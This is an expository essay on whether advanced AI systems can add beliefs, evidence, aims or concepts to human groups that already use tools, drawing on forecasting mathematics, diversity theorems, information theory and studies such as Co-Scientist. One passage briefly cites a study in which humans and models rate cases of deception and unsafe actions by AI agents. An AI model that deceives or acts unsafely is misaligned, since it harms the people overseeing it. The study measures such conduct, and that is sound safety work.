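# Can Advanced AI Add Perspectives That Human Groups With Tools Lack?

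## The question and what counts as a human group with tools

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge better than its members could separately. Tools have long been part of it. In a 1962 research report, the engineer Douglas Engelbart suggested that three people working together with computer aids would be more than three times as effective as one person with the same aids. Today a laboratory or a team of analysts works with search engines, databases, simulations and language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. A *human-plus-tool group* is a group of people together with the instruments, software and AI models they already use. An *advanced AI system* is one that is more capable or autonomous than those the group has. Could such a system give the group something it cannot otherwise reach? How would anyone measure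 that? Would it be a reason to build the system?

A microbiology laboratory that already has sequence databases, simulation software and a current language model might be offered a system that needs less direction, and that drafts, criticises and ranks hypotheses by itself over a couple of days. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues, a team centred on Imperial College London, ran a similar trial with Co-Scientist, a Google system of several cooperating AI agents. They had spent years working out how certain mobile pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread between bacterial species and carry antibiotic resistance. They had concluded, but not yet published, that the elements take tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and so get into new hosts.

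Penadés's team gave Co-Scientist the question with minimal background. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's own. In the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, Penadés said that the other four hypotheses all made sense, and said of one that "we never thought about it, and we're now working on that". The team's paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, also reports that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

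The BBC's headline is about the match, but the laboratory already believed that hypothesis, so the match is evidence of Co-Scientist's speed. The hypothesis the team had overlooked is a better candidate for something new, though the team was still working on it. To learn whether people could have found it without Co-Scientist, someone would have to put the same question to other microbiologists with the usual tools.

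### Four things a system might add

An *epistemic perspective* is the set of beliefs, sources of evidence, aims and concepts that an inquirer brings to a question. A newcomer can add to any of these.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how a single influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers, after which research on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for it in 1984. A panel of gastroenterologists in 1970 who all blamed stomach acid would have gained a lot from one colleague who disagreed.

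Thinking harder, however, does not produce evidence. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick had the theoretical tools, and Rosalind Franklin's X-ray diffraction data supplied the structural constraints that they built into the double helix.

A system might also propose an aim that nobody in the group was pursuing. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a system whose planner module proposes new research objectives after each round of results. A team searching for a stronger plastic might learn from such a planner that it should look for one that also breaks down in seawater.

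New concepts can also add a perspective. The computer scientist Ross King, who built the early robot scientist Adam, holds that a scientist can discover only what the available language can represent. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) considers it an unsolved problem how a machine could change its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not put there. Human history has clear cases of new concepts making discoveries possible. By the 1820s Niels Abel had proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. But mathematicians could not state which particular equations do have solutions of that type until Évariste Galois introduced the concept of a group of symmetries a few years later.

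By this sorting, Co-Scientist's contribution counts as a belief. The microbiologists chose the question and already used the terms "phage", "tail" and "host", and the system ran no experiment of its own.

### Marginal contribution

A natural measure of what the newcomer is worth is its *marginal contribution*:

V(group with system) − V(group)

where V is how well the group answers a set of questions, for instance the share it gets right. The choice of questions matters a good deal. If the group already answers all of them, no system can contribute anything. And a new aim or a new concept may show its worth in questions that nobody had thought to put on the list, so a score on a fixed list will tend to undercount both.

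Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out the same difference for a single decision-maker. They define a source's value as how much it could reduce expected loss compared with the best decision possible without it. The AI's marginal value is then the value of the AI and the person's knowledge together, minus the value of the person's knowledge alone. They prove that this marginal value can be any multiple of the AI's value alone, from zero upwards.

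Their example of a large multiple is a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system, using independent evidence, each catch 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm makes the disease only 6.5% likely, which may be too little to justify treatment. Two alarms make it 83.1% likely.

By contrast, an AI adds less when its evidence overlaps with the person's. Suppose the person has 50 equally informative pieces of evidence, the AI has 40, and each reports only an average. If all the AI's pieces are new to the person, hearing its average is as useful as getting 40 new pieces. If the person already has half of them, that value falls to 12.5 pieces, according to a formula that Amin and colleagues derive. If the person already has 36 of the 40, it falls to about 1.1, even though the AI alone is just as accurate. They argue that the overlapping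 share stays roughly constant across model generations as long as the models draw on the same pool of information, and that a new sensor or type of data can change it.

People often don't make the best possible use of what they hear, though the discussion so far assumes they do. A doctor who treats an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent confirmation of their own reading of it counts the same image twice. Amin and colleagues show that the harm from misusing new information can exceed its value, so that the person does worse with the AI than without it. V must therefore measure what the group actually achieves, and a marginal contribution can be negative.

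Researchers on human-AI teams more often ask about complementarity, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats as a yes-or-no property: the team has it if its error is lower than the person's alone and the AI's alone. The two measures can disagree. If people are wrong 30% of the time, an AI 10% and the team 15%, the AI has contributed 15 points and there is no complementarity. (The team would have done better to let the AI answer.)

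### Accurate, fast or different

Whether an AI system is more accurate than a human group is a separate question from whether it sees things the group misses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with committees of three human raters on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The committees, working without AI help, got 62.5% right, and one model, Claude Sonnet, got 65.3%. Those scores don't show how often the two differed: the committees were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse held on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Nobody has that knowledge, and the rules that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between the answers gained almost nothing on average.

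A source can also be accurate without being different. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, but the models gave Euclid's every time. That proof is correct, but it doesn't help a group that already knows it. Being different isn't useful by itself either, since a source that answers at random differs from everyone.

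People most often mistake speed for a new perspective, partly because it has the same effect on V under a deadline. A group with a month to answer may miss a hypothesis that it would have reached in three years. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) illustrates the distinction with laboratory equipment: a more dexterous robot arm changes which experiments a laboratory can do, while better statistical inference changes how many measurements each result requires. Each claim needs its own comparison, with the other factor held fixed. For a group, this means comparing it with the AI system once under a tight time limit and once under a generous one. If the gap closes when the group has more time, the system's advantage was speed.

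### Three baselines

The second term of the formula, V(group), depends on what counts as the group. The group could be people alone, people with ordinary software such as databases, search engines and simulations, or people who also have current AI models.

Ordinary software already helps people form beliefs that nobody held before. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected separate medical literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. These connections, which a reader with a good index could make, led him to a hypothesis about fish oil and the syndrome when no publication had directly linked the two.

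Here, "present AI models" mostly means language models. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They then adjust it using feedback, typically people's judgements of which answers are better, and train it further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

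The choice of baseline can change how much a new system contributes and even reverse the ranking of two systems. The invented figures below give a group's score out of 100 questions before and after it gets either X, a better language model of the familiar type, or Y, a system that runs its own measurements.

| The group already has | Score now | Score with X | X adds | Score with Y | Y adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
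| only its members | 50 | 80 | 30 | 58 | 8 |
| ordinary software | 62 | 81 | 19 | 71 | 9 |
| present AI models | 78 | 82 | 4 | 88 | 10 |

Anyone who compares AI with unaided people will buy X, but a group that already has a language model should buy Y. Most published studies compare AI with unaided people, which suits many purposes but is the wrong comparison here. On the policy side, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds refer to increasing what people can do without specifying whether those people already have AI assistance.

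The baselines also change as groups adopt new tools. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, was an advanced system in 2021. Its database now covers more than 200 million proteins, according to King, and biologists use it as a reference. By definition, it adds nothing further to a group that already uses it, even if the group would do much worse without it.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found it increasingly hard to test how developers work without AI. Its study of early 2025 had found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. In August 2025 it began a second study, again randomly allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Developers who took part in both studies now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR does not trust this figure,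 because an increasing number of developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. This probably makes the speedup look smaller than it was. The study measured time, not perspective, but studies of perspective face the same problem, since groups without AI are becoming hard to recruit and test. Any measurement of what AI adds to a group should therefore include its date and a list of the tools the group already had.

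### Tool or member

Language models fall somewhere between tools, such as a pocket calculator, and group members, such as a new colleague. The formula for marginal contribution works whether we count them as tools or members. The classification still matters for aims, because software that only carries out requests has few opportunities to contribute one.

Autonomy is the usual criterion. King grades it in six levels, from software that only performs requested calculations (level 0), through systems that choose and run experiments within a question that people have set (level 3), to systems that would identify important problems and create new concepts and methods without human intervention (level 5). He adds that a higher level does not guarantee better work, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial results. *Embodied AI for Scientific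 Discovery* replaces the single scale with four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. These questions seem more useful here because a system can be highly autonomous while a person still sets its aim. For example, a robotic laboratory may run unattended for a month towards a target set by a chemist and produce plenty of new evidence.

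Perhaps choosing the questions is what makes an AI system a member of the group rather than a tool. By that test, few systems were members in mid-2026. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) examines three prominent cases, including Co-Scientist's, in which laboratory tests supported hypotheses from AI agents. People had selected the problem in all three. But the test gives an odd result for a system like SAGA. Scientists approve or revise each new objective in its "co-pilot" mode and nobody does in "autopilot", so the same program would become a member of the team when someone changed a setting.

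Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, instead place the boundary at whether a system takes initiative and persists over time. They put an AI teammate named Alex Ivy into 17 student teams for five weekly sessions. It spoke up unprompted, in some teams to question a quick consensus and in others to draw in someone who had gone quiet. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses a more demanding test, which is whether a model acts when the team needs something that is nobody's job and nobody has asked for. Initiative is easy to build into a system, though. Alex Ivy's came from a component that watched the chat for conditions its designers had listed, so it could interrupt a group at the right moment without having any aim that the designers had not given it.

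*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a full team member would itself help negotiate who does what. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead count an AI system as an epistemic agent if it pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shapes what others come to know. They leave aside whether an AI system can have justified beliefs.

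None of these criteria draws a sharp line, and wanting one is probably a mistake. It is more informative to record, for each system, who picked the question, who started the work and who judged the result. With Co-Scientist at Imperial, the scientists did all three, so it counts as a tool by nearly any of these criteria. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* also presents it as an aid for experts, not a way to automate science completely. Co-Scientist still gave the scientists a hypothesis they had not thought of, so a system can add a belief without being a member of the group.

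## What a different perspective is worth to a group

Co-Scientist's extra hypothesis was valuable to the Imperial team because they had missed it, but its value is hard to measure. Numerical estimates are easier to study. When about 800 people at a country fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox in 1906, a typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, but the average of all the guesses was off by less than one pound. Scott Page uses this case in *Leveraging Diversity* to illustrate the diversity prediction theorem, a piece of algebra that relates a group's error to the errors of its members.

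Let θ be the truth, s the answer of any one member, and c the mean of all the answers. A member's error has two parts:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term, 2(s − c)(c − θ), disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives the theorem:

(c − θ)² = average of (s − θ)² − average of (s − c)²

The squared error of a group's mean answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. The variance is therefore the group's *aggregation gain*, the reduction in squared error from averaging the answers. The equation holds for any list of numbers, even if the answers are not sensible.

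Suppose the correct answer is 50 and three people say 44, 46 and 48. An AI system then joins them, and the group takes the plain average of all four answers.

| Answers | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 46, 48 | 46 | 18.67 | 2.67 | 16 |
| and a system that says 45 | 45.75 | 20.25 | 2.19 | 18.06 |
| and a system that says 56 | 48.5 | 23 | 20.75 | 2.25 |
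| and a system that says 80 | 54.5 | 239 | 218.75 | 20.25 |

Adding the system that answers 45 makes the group's average worse, while adding the one that answers 56 makes it much better, even though 45 is closer to the truth. All three people had guessed too low, and 45 is another low guess. In the last row, the variance is enormous but the average error has grown even more, so unusual answers are not worth collecting for their own sake. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) likewise concludes that the more diverse of two groups is sure to have the better average only if their members are equally accurate on average.

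### How much weight a source deserves

A system that said exactly 50 would have reduced the squared error only to 9, because its answer would count for a quarter of the average. A group that knows its members' track records can do better by giving them different weights. John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, analyse those weights for two sources.

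Suppose that neither source is biased, so each is right on average over many questions. Let s1 be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the more accurate source's errors and s2 that of the less accurate source's. Let r be their *error correlation*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The combined error is smallest when the less accurate source gets the weight

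(s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

and the other source gets the rest. This weight is positive only if r is below s1/s2.

That rule applies whether an AI system joins people or people join an AI system. In the invented figures below, people have an error size of 4. They work first with a system slightly less accurate than they are, and then with one twice as accurate.

| More accurate source | Less accurate source | Threshold for r | Actual r | Weight on the less accurate source | Combined error size |
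|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people (4) | AI (5) | 0.8 | 0 | 39% | 3.1 |
| people (4) | AI (5) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% | 3.8 |
| AI (2) | people (4) | 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 1.8 |
| AI (2) | people (4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 2.0 |

A mediocre AI system can thus deserve considerable weight if its mistakes are unlike people's. But when the AI is much better than the people working with it, they need to differ from it more than it had to differ from them when it was weaker. If its errors shrank to 1, the threshold for people would fall to 0.25. A doctor who has examined the patient might still meet that threshold, but one who has read only the same file as the AI probably would not.

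When r is above the threshold, the formula gives the worse source a negative weight. Suppose two thermometers tend to err in the same direction and the cheap one errs by more. If the cheap one reads lower, the good one is probably reading low as well, and the gap between them indicates how far to raise the good one's reading. So in theory, the worse source is useless only when r is exactly at the threshold. In practice, people have to estimate r from past errors, and Radchenko and colleagues find that the weights become very unstable when two sources are highly correlated and about equally accurate. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero.

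### How many independent sources a group has

For larger groups, suppose that N sources are unbiased and equally accurate and that every pair has the same error correlation r. Averaging them multiplies the expected squared error of a single source by (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Averaging M independent sources would multiply it by 1/M. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of sources:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

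Ten people whose errors have a correlation r of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent people. A hundred are worth 1.98, and a group of any size is worth less than 2, because the formula approaches 1/r as the group grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits for a more general model in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described them as "remarkably low".

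The ten people could add either ninety more colleagues like themselves or one outsider who is as accurate as each of them but makes unrelated errors. The ninety colleagues would raise the effective number by 0.16, while the outsider would raise it by 1 if the group weights the answers properly.

Extra copies of an AI model tend to add little because they make many of the same errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured an error correlation of 0.906 between repeated answers from the same model. At that correlation, thirty copies are worth 1.10 independent ones.

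The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that every pair is equally correlated, but *Effective Sample Size* (Leinster, 2014) gives an example with unequal correlations in which a higher correlation makes the best-weighted combination more precise. Estimates based on a single average correlation can also understate how often everyone is wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on 3.3% of one set of questions, about thirty times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from their average correlation.

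### Getting stuck in different places

A team designing an engine can search for a better design, with one person improving on what another has found. Averaging doesn't help, since the average of two designs may not run. Hong and Page (2004) simulated this kind of search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In one simulation, 2,000 possible solutions were arranged around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver, or agent, had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solutions that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. The next agent then continued from that point, and the team finished when no member could find a higher value. With steps of up to 12 places, teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.56, while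 teams of ten randomly chosen agents averaged 94.53. The best agents tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four assumptions:

- Each agent ends its search at a solution at least as good as the one it started from, and gains nothing by searching again from there.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
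- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, some agent in the pool can improve on it.
- One agent has the highest average score.

The theorem concerns agents drawn at random from a pool, where the same agent can be drawn more than once. With probability 1, there is a team size at which a random team outperforms an equally large team of the best agents from a larger random draw. A large enough random team includes every type of agent, so it never gets stuck. If the larger draw is large enough, the team of the best agents consists entirely of copies of the top agent, so it gets stuck wherever that agent alone would.

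In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the added assumption that no two solutions have the same value. With that assumption, she wrote, it shows only that a team containing everyone beats many copies of one member. Her example has six agents, and an employer compares fifty picked at random with the best fifty out of 10,000 picks. This requires picking the same agents repeatedly, which a real employer cannot do.

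She also reran the simulation and agreed that random teams beat the best agents. But teams she selected to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random team, so she attributed the result to randomness.

Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result, and that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page, and Thompson after them, used a measure that compares agents' step lengths position by position. By that measure, the agents (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are completely different, though they look the same distances ahead. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that some kinds of diverse team regularly beat random ones.

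Grim and colleagues reproduced the original finding too, with random teams ahead in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, but they doubt that we can learn much about experts from it. The values around the circle are random, so an agent that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, and the "best" agents are little more than the luckiest ones. When they made neighbouring solutions similar in value, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of experts usually beat diverse teams. This seems the right limit on the result. Most research problems have some structure that experts have learned to exploit, and a group should want an unusual newcomer most where its experts keep getting stuck at the same point.

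Thompson's complaint about cloning has less force for AI, because a company can fill a team with copies of its best model. She notes that algorithms can duplicate each other exactly, so ten copies of one set to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times. But copies of a language model don't all have to paint the same wall, because their answers vary from run to run and someone can assign each copy a different wall.

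### Keeping alternatives alive

A community also has to decide which ideas to work on. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this the *division of cognitive labour*. Suppose that ten researchers can choose between two methods. If all ten use the more promising one, it has a 60% chance of success. If only seven use it, its chance falls to 55%, but the other three have a 30% chance with the second method. If the two outcomes are independent, splitting up raises the chance of at least one success to 68.5%. But if each researcher picks the method more likely to work, all ten will pick the first.

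Kitcher's solution relies on researchers' desire for credit. If those who use a successful method share the credit equally, each of the ten can expect 6% of it, while each of the three on the neglected method can expect 10%. Researchers therefore have a reason to spread out across methods, even if none of them cares about the division of labour.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how groups respond as evidence comes in. In his simulations, scientists choose between two methods, test whichever one currently looks better, and share their results. If the better method has a few unlucky trials and everyone hears about them immediately, everyone may abandon it, and nobody then collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Communities in which each scientist saw only some of the others' results took longer to agree but were more often right. Stubborn initial beliefs also helped, but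 combining them with limited sharing did harm because the disagreement lasted too long. Disagreement protects a group when it lasts while the evidence is thin and then ends. Gastroenterologists had too little disagreement when they gave up on the bacterial explanation of ulcers after one influential study.

Wu (2024, *Better than best*) found a related effect in simulations of groups whose members copy one another's solutions. A group in which each member copies a randomly chosen solution that beats their own can end up with better solutions than a group in which everyone copies the best one.

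A new AI system could help a community by continuing to work on an idea that everyone else has dropped. It could also harm the community if every laboratory consults the same system and gets the same early verdict.

### Teams of AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo apply these results to AI itself. They expect breakthroughs to come from varied teams of AI agents rather than one superintelligent model. Drawing on Hong and Page, Zollman, and Kitcher, they argue that a varied team searches more widely, is slower to settle on a misleading answer, and can include both bold and careful members. They add that disagreement does less harm in AI teams than in human ones, since differences in training cause no personal friction between models. They also maintain that none of these mechanisms depends on specifically human features.

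People bring differences to a group without anyone having to design them. They had different teachers and worked in different laboratories, and some have risked their careers on an unpopular idea. Copies of one model share their training, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that a model criticising its own answer will generally miss what it missed the first time. They propose creating variety by sampling answers with more randomness, writing prompts that assign different perspectives, and using models that differ in training data or architecture.

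Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 small models to estimate quantities that can only be guessed at, and compared teams of AI agents with single agents. No people took part. Using a team of thirty copies of a model instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7%. Adding randomness changed team error by about 1% at most, and giving the agents different prompts produced a gain too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Combining five different models of similar accuracy helped more, reducing error by 6.6% compared with their separate teams, though no combination beat the most accurate model. Three rounds of debate made the agents' answers much more alike but did not change the error they shared.

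These models are far weaker than the leading ones, and the task was hard for teamwork. None of the agents could look anything up or run a test. Copies that gather evidence in different places could develop differences that thirty copies answering from memory can't.

Zollman's mechanism also requires group members to change their minds when the evidence changes. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested this with groups of five AI agents. The agents discussed a false claim, for example that eating only lemons cures cancer, and then received an authoritative correction. In some groups, each agent was prompted to find a different flaw in the consensus whenever the answers became too similar. With GPT-4o mini, these prompts raised the share of groups that gave up the false claim by 17.7 percentage points, while giving agents fixed personalities lowered it by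 8.1 points. This matches Zollman's finding about temporary and permanent disagreement.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same prompt made the answers more varied but did not change how many groups recovered. In the sample that Arman examined, 94% of that model's responses to the prompt were new arguments for the same false conclusion, compared with 24% for GPT-4o mini. Varied arguments are therefore poor evidence that a group of AI agents is open to correction.

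Kitcher's incentive doesn't automatically apply to AI models either, because a model has no career to advance unless its developers build in an equivalent. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest doing so by giving models partly conflicting objectives and rewarding those that diverge successfully. That seems feasible, but the variety would then come from the developers' choices, and developers who compete on the same tests have reasons to choose similarly.

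Their argument compares a varied AI team with a single AI model. It doesn't establish that a more advanced model would help people who already use several. If anything, it favours building a different kind of system over a stronger version of what they have.

### What the models take for granted

All these results start from differences and derive their consequences. The diversity prediction theorem takes the answers as given, and the weighting rule takes r as given. Hong and Page assume that for any imperfect solution, some agent in the pool can improve on it. None of this shows that an AI system differs from a particular group of people in a useful way. To learn whether one does, someone has to give both the same questions and compare their mistakes.

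Most of the models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer, which leaves out groups whose members have different aims.

Hong and Page also make good answers easy to recognise, because their agents can see at once whether a new solution has a higher value than the old one. Real groups often can't, and a newcomer's correct answer may lose the vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 AI models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, recommend that people who disagree exchange their reasons as well as their verdicts. That would at least give a lone correct member a way to persuade the others.

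## Whether a system trained on human records can know more than they contain

A language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote, and the group it might join can read the same text. A sceptic can therefore argue that the model offers only speed. The strongest version of this argument comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another.

### The data processing inequality

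Let W be some fact about the world, X the human records that bear on it, and Y an AI model computed from those records. The entropy H(W) measures in bits how uncertain W is. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. H(W | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has X. The *mutual information* between X and W is the difference:

I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W | X)

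The *data processing inequality* applies whenever Y depends on W only through X:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

X and Y together reveal exactly as much about W as X alone, because Y adds only calculation and perhaps some random choices unrelated to W. Y alone can't reveal more than the two together, so it can't reveal more about W than X does.

Suppose four people are equally likely to have committed a burglary, and the police files rule out two of them. The files contain one bit of information about who did it. A program that reads only the files can't narrow the list further, however clever it is. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that has every paper a model learned from already has all the model's information about nature.

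The mathematics is correct, but the definition of H(W | X) assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. It uses the exact probability of each possible W given X, and anyone who can calculate those probabilities has already drawn every conclusion that follows from X.

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. A number determines its prime factors, so by the standard measure of information, a program that prints them adds zero bits for anyone who already has the product. Most readers would still not know, without being told, that the primes are 1,009 and 1,013, though a calculator can confirm it in seconds. If the primes have hundreds of digits each, a computer can multiply them almost instantly, but finding them from the product can take longer than anyone can wait. Much encryption relies on this difference in difficulty. Someone who obtains the factors can read messages that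 were unreadable before, even though the factors added no information by the standard measure.

### What limited computation changes

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. They fix a time limit and consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within it. They then pick the program that minimises this sum:

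length of the program + expected number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help

The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that such an observer can learn. The remaining bits are its *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. The string 010101... has little of either, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses have maximal entropy but almost no epiplexity, since no program can predict them. An encrypted message looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

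With this measure, Finzi and colleagues re-examine three results that hold for observers with unlimited computation. One is that a fixed procedure can't add information to its input. They tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a rule updates every cell at once, based only on that cell and its two neighbours. They ran several rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

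| Rule | Behaviour | Progress of the language models | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | near-perfect prediction, quickly | low | low |
| 30 | looks random | none | low | high |
| 54 | irregular, with recurring patterns | slow but continuing | high | medium |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but running rule 54 produced a lot for the models to learn.

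Information theory also implies that the total information in two pieces of data doesn't depend on their order. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final position. Working out the position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while working out the moves from the position is much harder. Putting the position first made the data less predictable but gave it higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from position-first data were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

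The remaining result is that a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that generated it. Finzi and colleagues answer with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. To predict the name on the last page, a reader has to reason backwards from the clues, which the author never had to do. Finzi and colleagues built a small version by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding some of the starting cells, which a model had to infer to predict the outcome. The computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if it was checking every possibility. Five hidden cells allow 32 starting rows, and ten allow 1,024. In an easier version, models learned to estimate missing probabilities from the sequences they were reading, although the program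 that generated the sequences did no estimating.

The murder mystery is the most useful of these cases for a human group. Scientific papers contain traces of causes that their writers never worked out, and a model that predicts the papers well may have to represent some of those causes. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is relevant to a given task. It also counts structure that people already know, and in these experiments the researchers chose the rules themselves. The experiments refute the sceptic's inference, but they don't show a model that has learned something its readers don't know.

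More computation doesn't always uncover more structure, either. In another test with rule 54, models with enough computation to run the rule step by step suddenly needed only a short program, and the measured epiplexity fell.

Part of the sceptic's argument is correct. Computation can reveal only what the records determine or make likely. If nobody has sampled the bacteria in a certain cave, no amount of reasoning about published papers will yield their exact DNA sequences.

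### Models that outperform their teachers

Because human records have many authors, a model can combine what they knew. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the title word to describe a model that does better than every expert whose examples it learned from. They trained small language models on text records of online chess games, excluding players rated above a set ceiling. The models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model almost always choose its most probable move. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed that rating.

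Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the others spread evenly over ten different mistakes. A model that copies this mixture faithfully will play the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move will play it every time. They prove that, if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, faithful copying can't beat the best expert, but choosing the most common answer can if the mistakes are scattered. They link the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its training games.

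Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In one test, each of 100 experts had 20% of the facts right, and their errors were independent. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. In another, the experts shared misconceptions about subjects outside their expertise, so a vote among them would give wrong answers. The model was still almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and each wrote mainly about what they knew.

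Both studies compare a model with its individual teachers. A human group can also vote, or refer each question to the member who knows the subject, so neither result shows that a model would add anything new to such a group. However, the model can combine records from far more people than could meet as a group.

### Facts that nobody has put together

Separate literatures are a more promising source of new knowledge, as Don Swanson found when he connected papers on fish oil with papers on a circulatory disorder. Abreu and colleagues also tested a simple version of this, in which one expert might know who employs a person and another might know where that employer has its headquarters, but no expert knows both. A model with a billion parameters learned almost all the single facts. It was also given 80,000 examples of two facts combined within one expert's field.

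When the questions required facts from two fields, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guesses based on which words tend to occur together. Training the model on more varied phrasings raised its score to 37%. Letting it write out the connecting fact before answering raised the score to over 60%.

The model had learned both halves of nearly every answer but usually failed to join them, so training on all the relevant facts does not guarantee that a model can combine them. A database of the same facts would have answered every question, but someone would have had to ask them, and in real research the hard part is knowing what to ask. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, too many for any group to examine. A system that could pick out the few pairs worth testing in a laboratory would add a lot. Abreu and colleagues did not test that ability, because they supplied the questions.

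### Evidence beyond human records

An AI system doesn't have to learn only from what people have written. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and became better than any person by playing against itself, a method called self-play. The rules and the training procedure take little space to write down, but the trained network takes up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as a prime example of what computation can create. Its training added no new evidence about the outside world, since the rules of chess determine who has won. The rules were enough because they define the game completely, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a living cell or a stock market.

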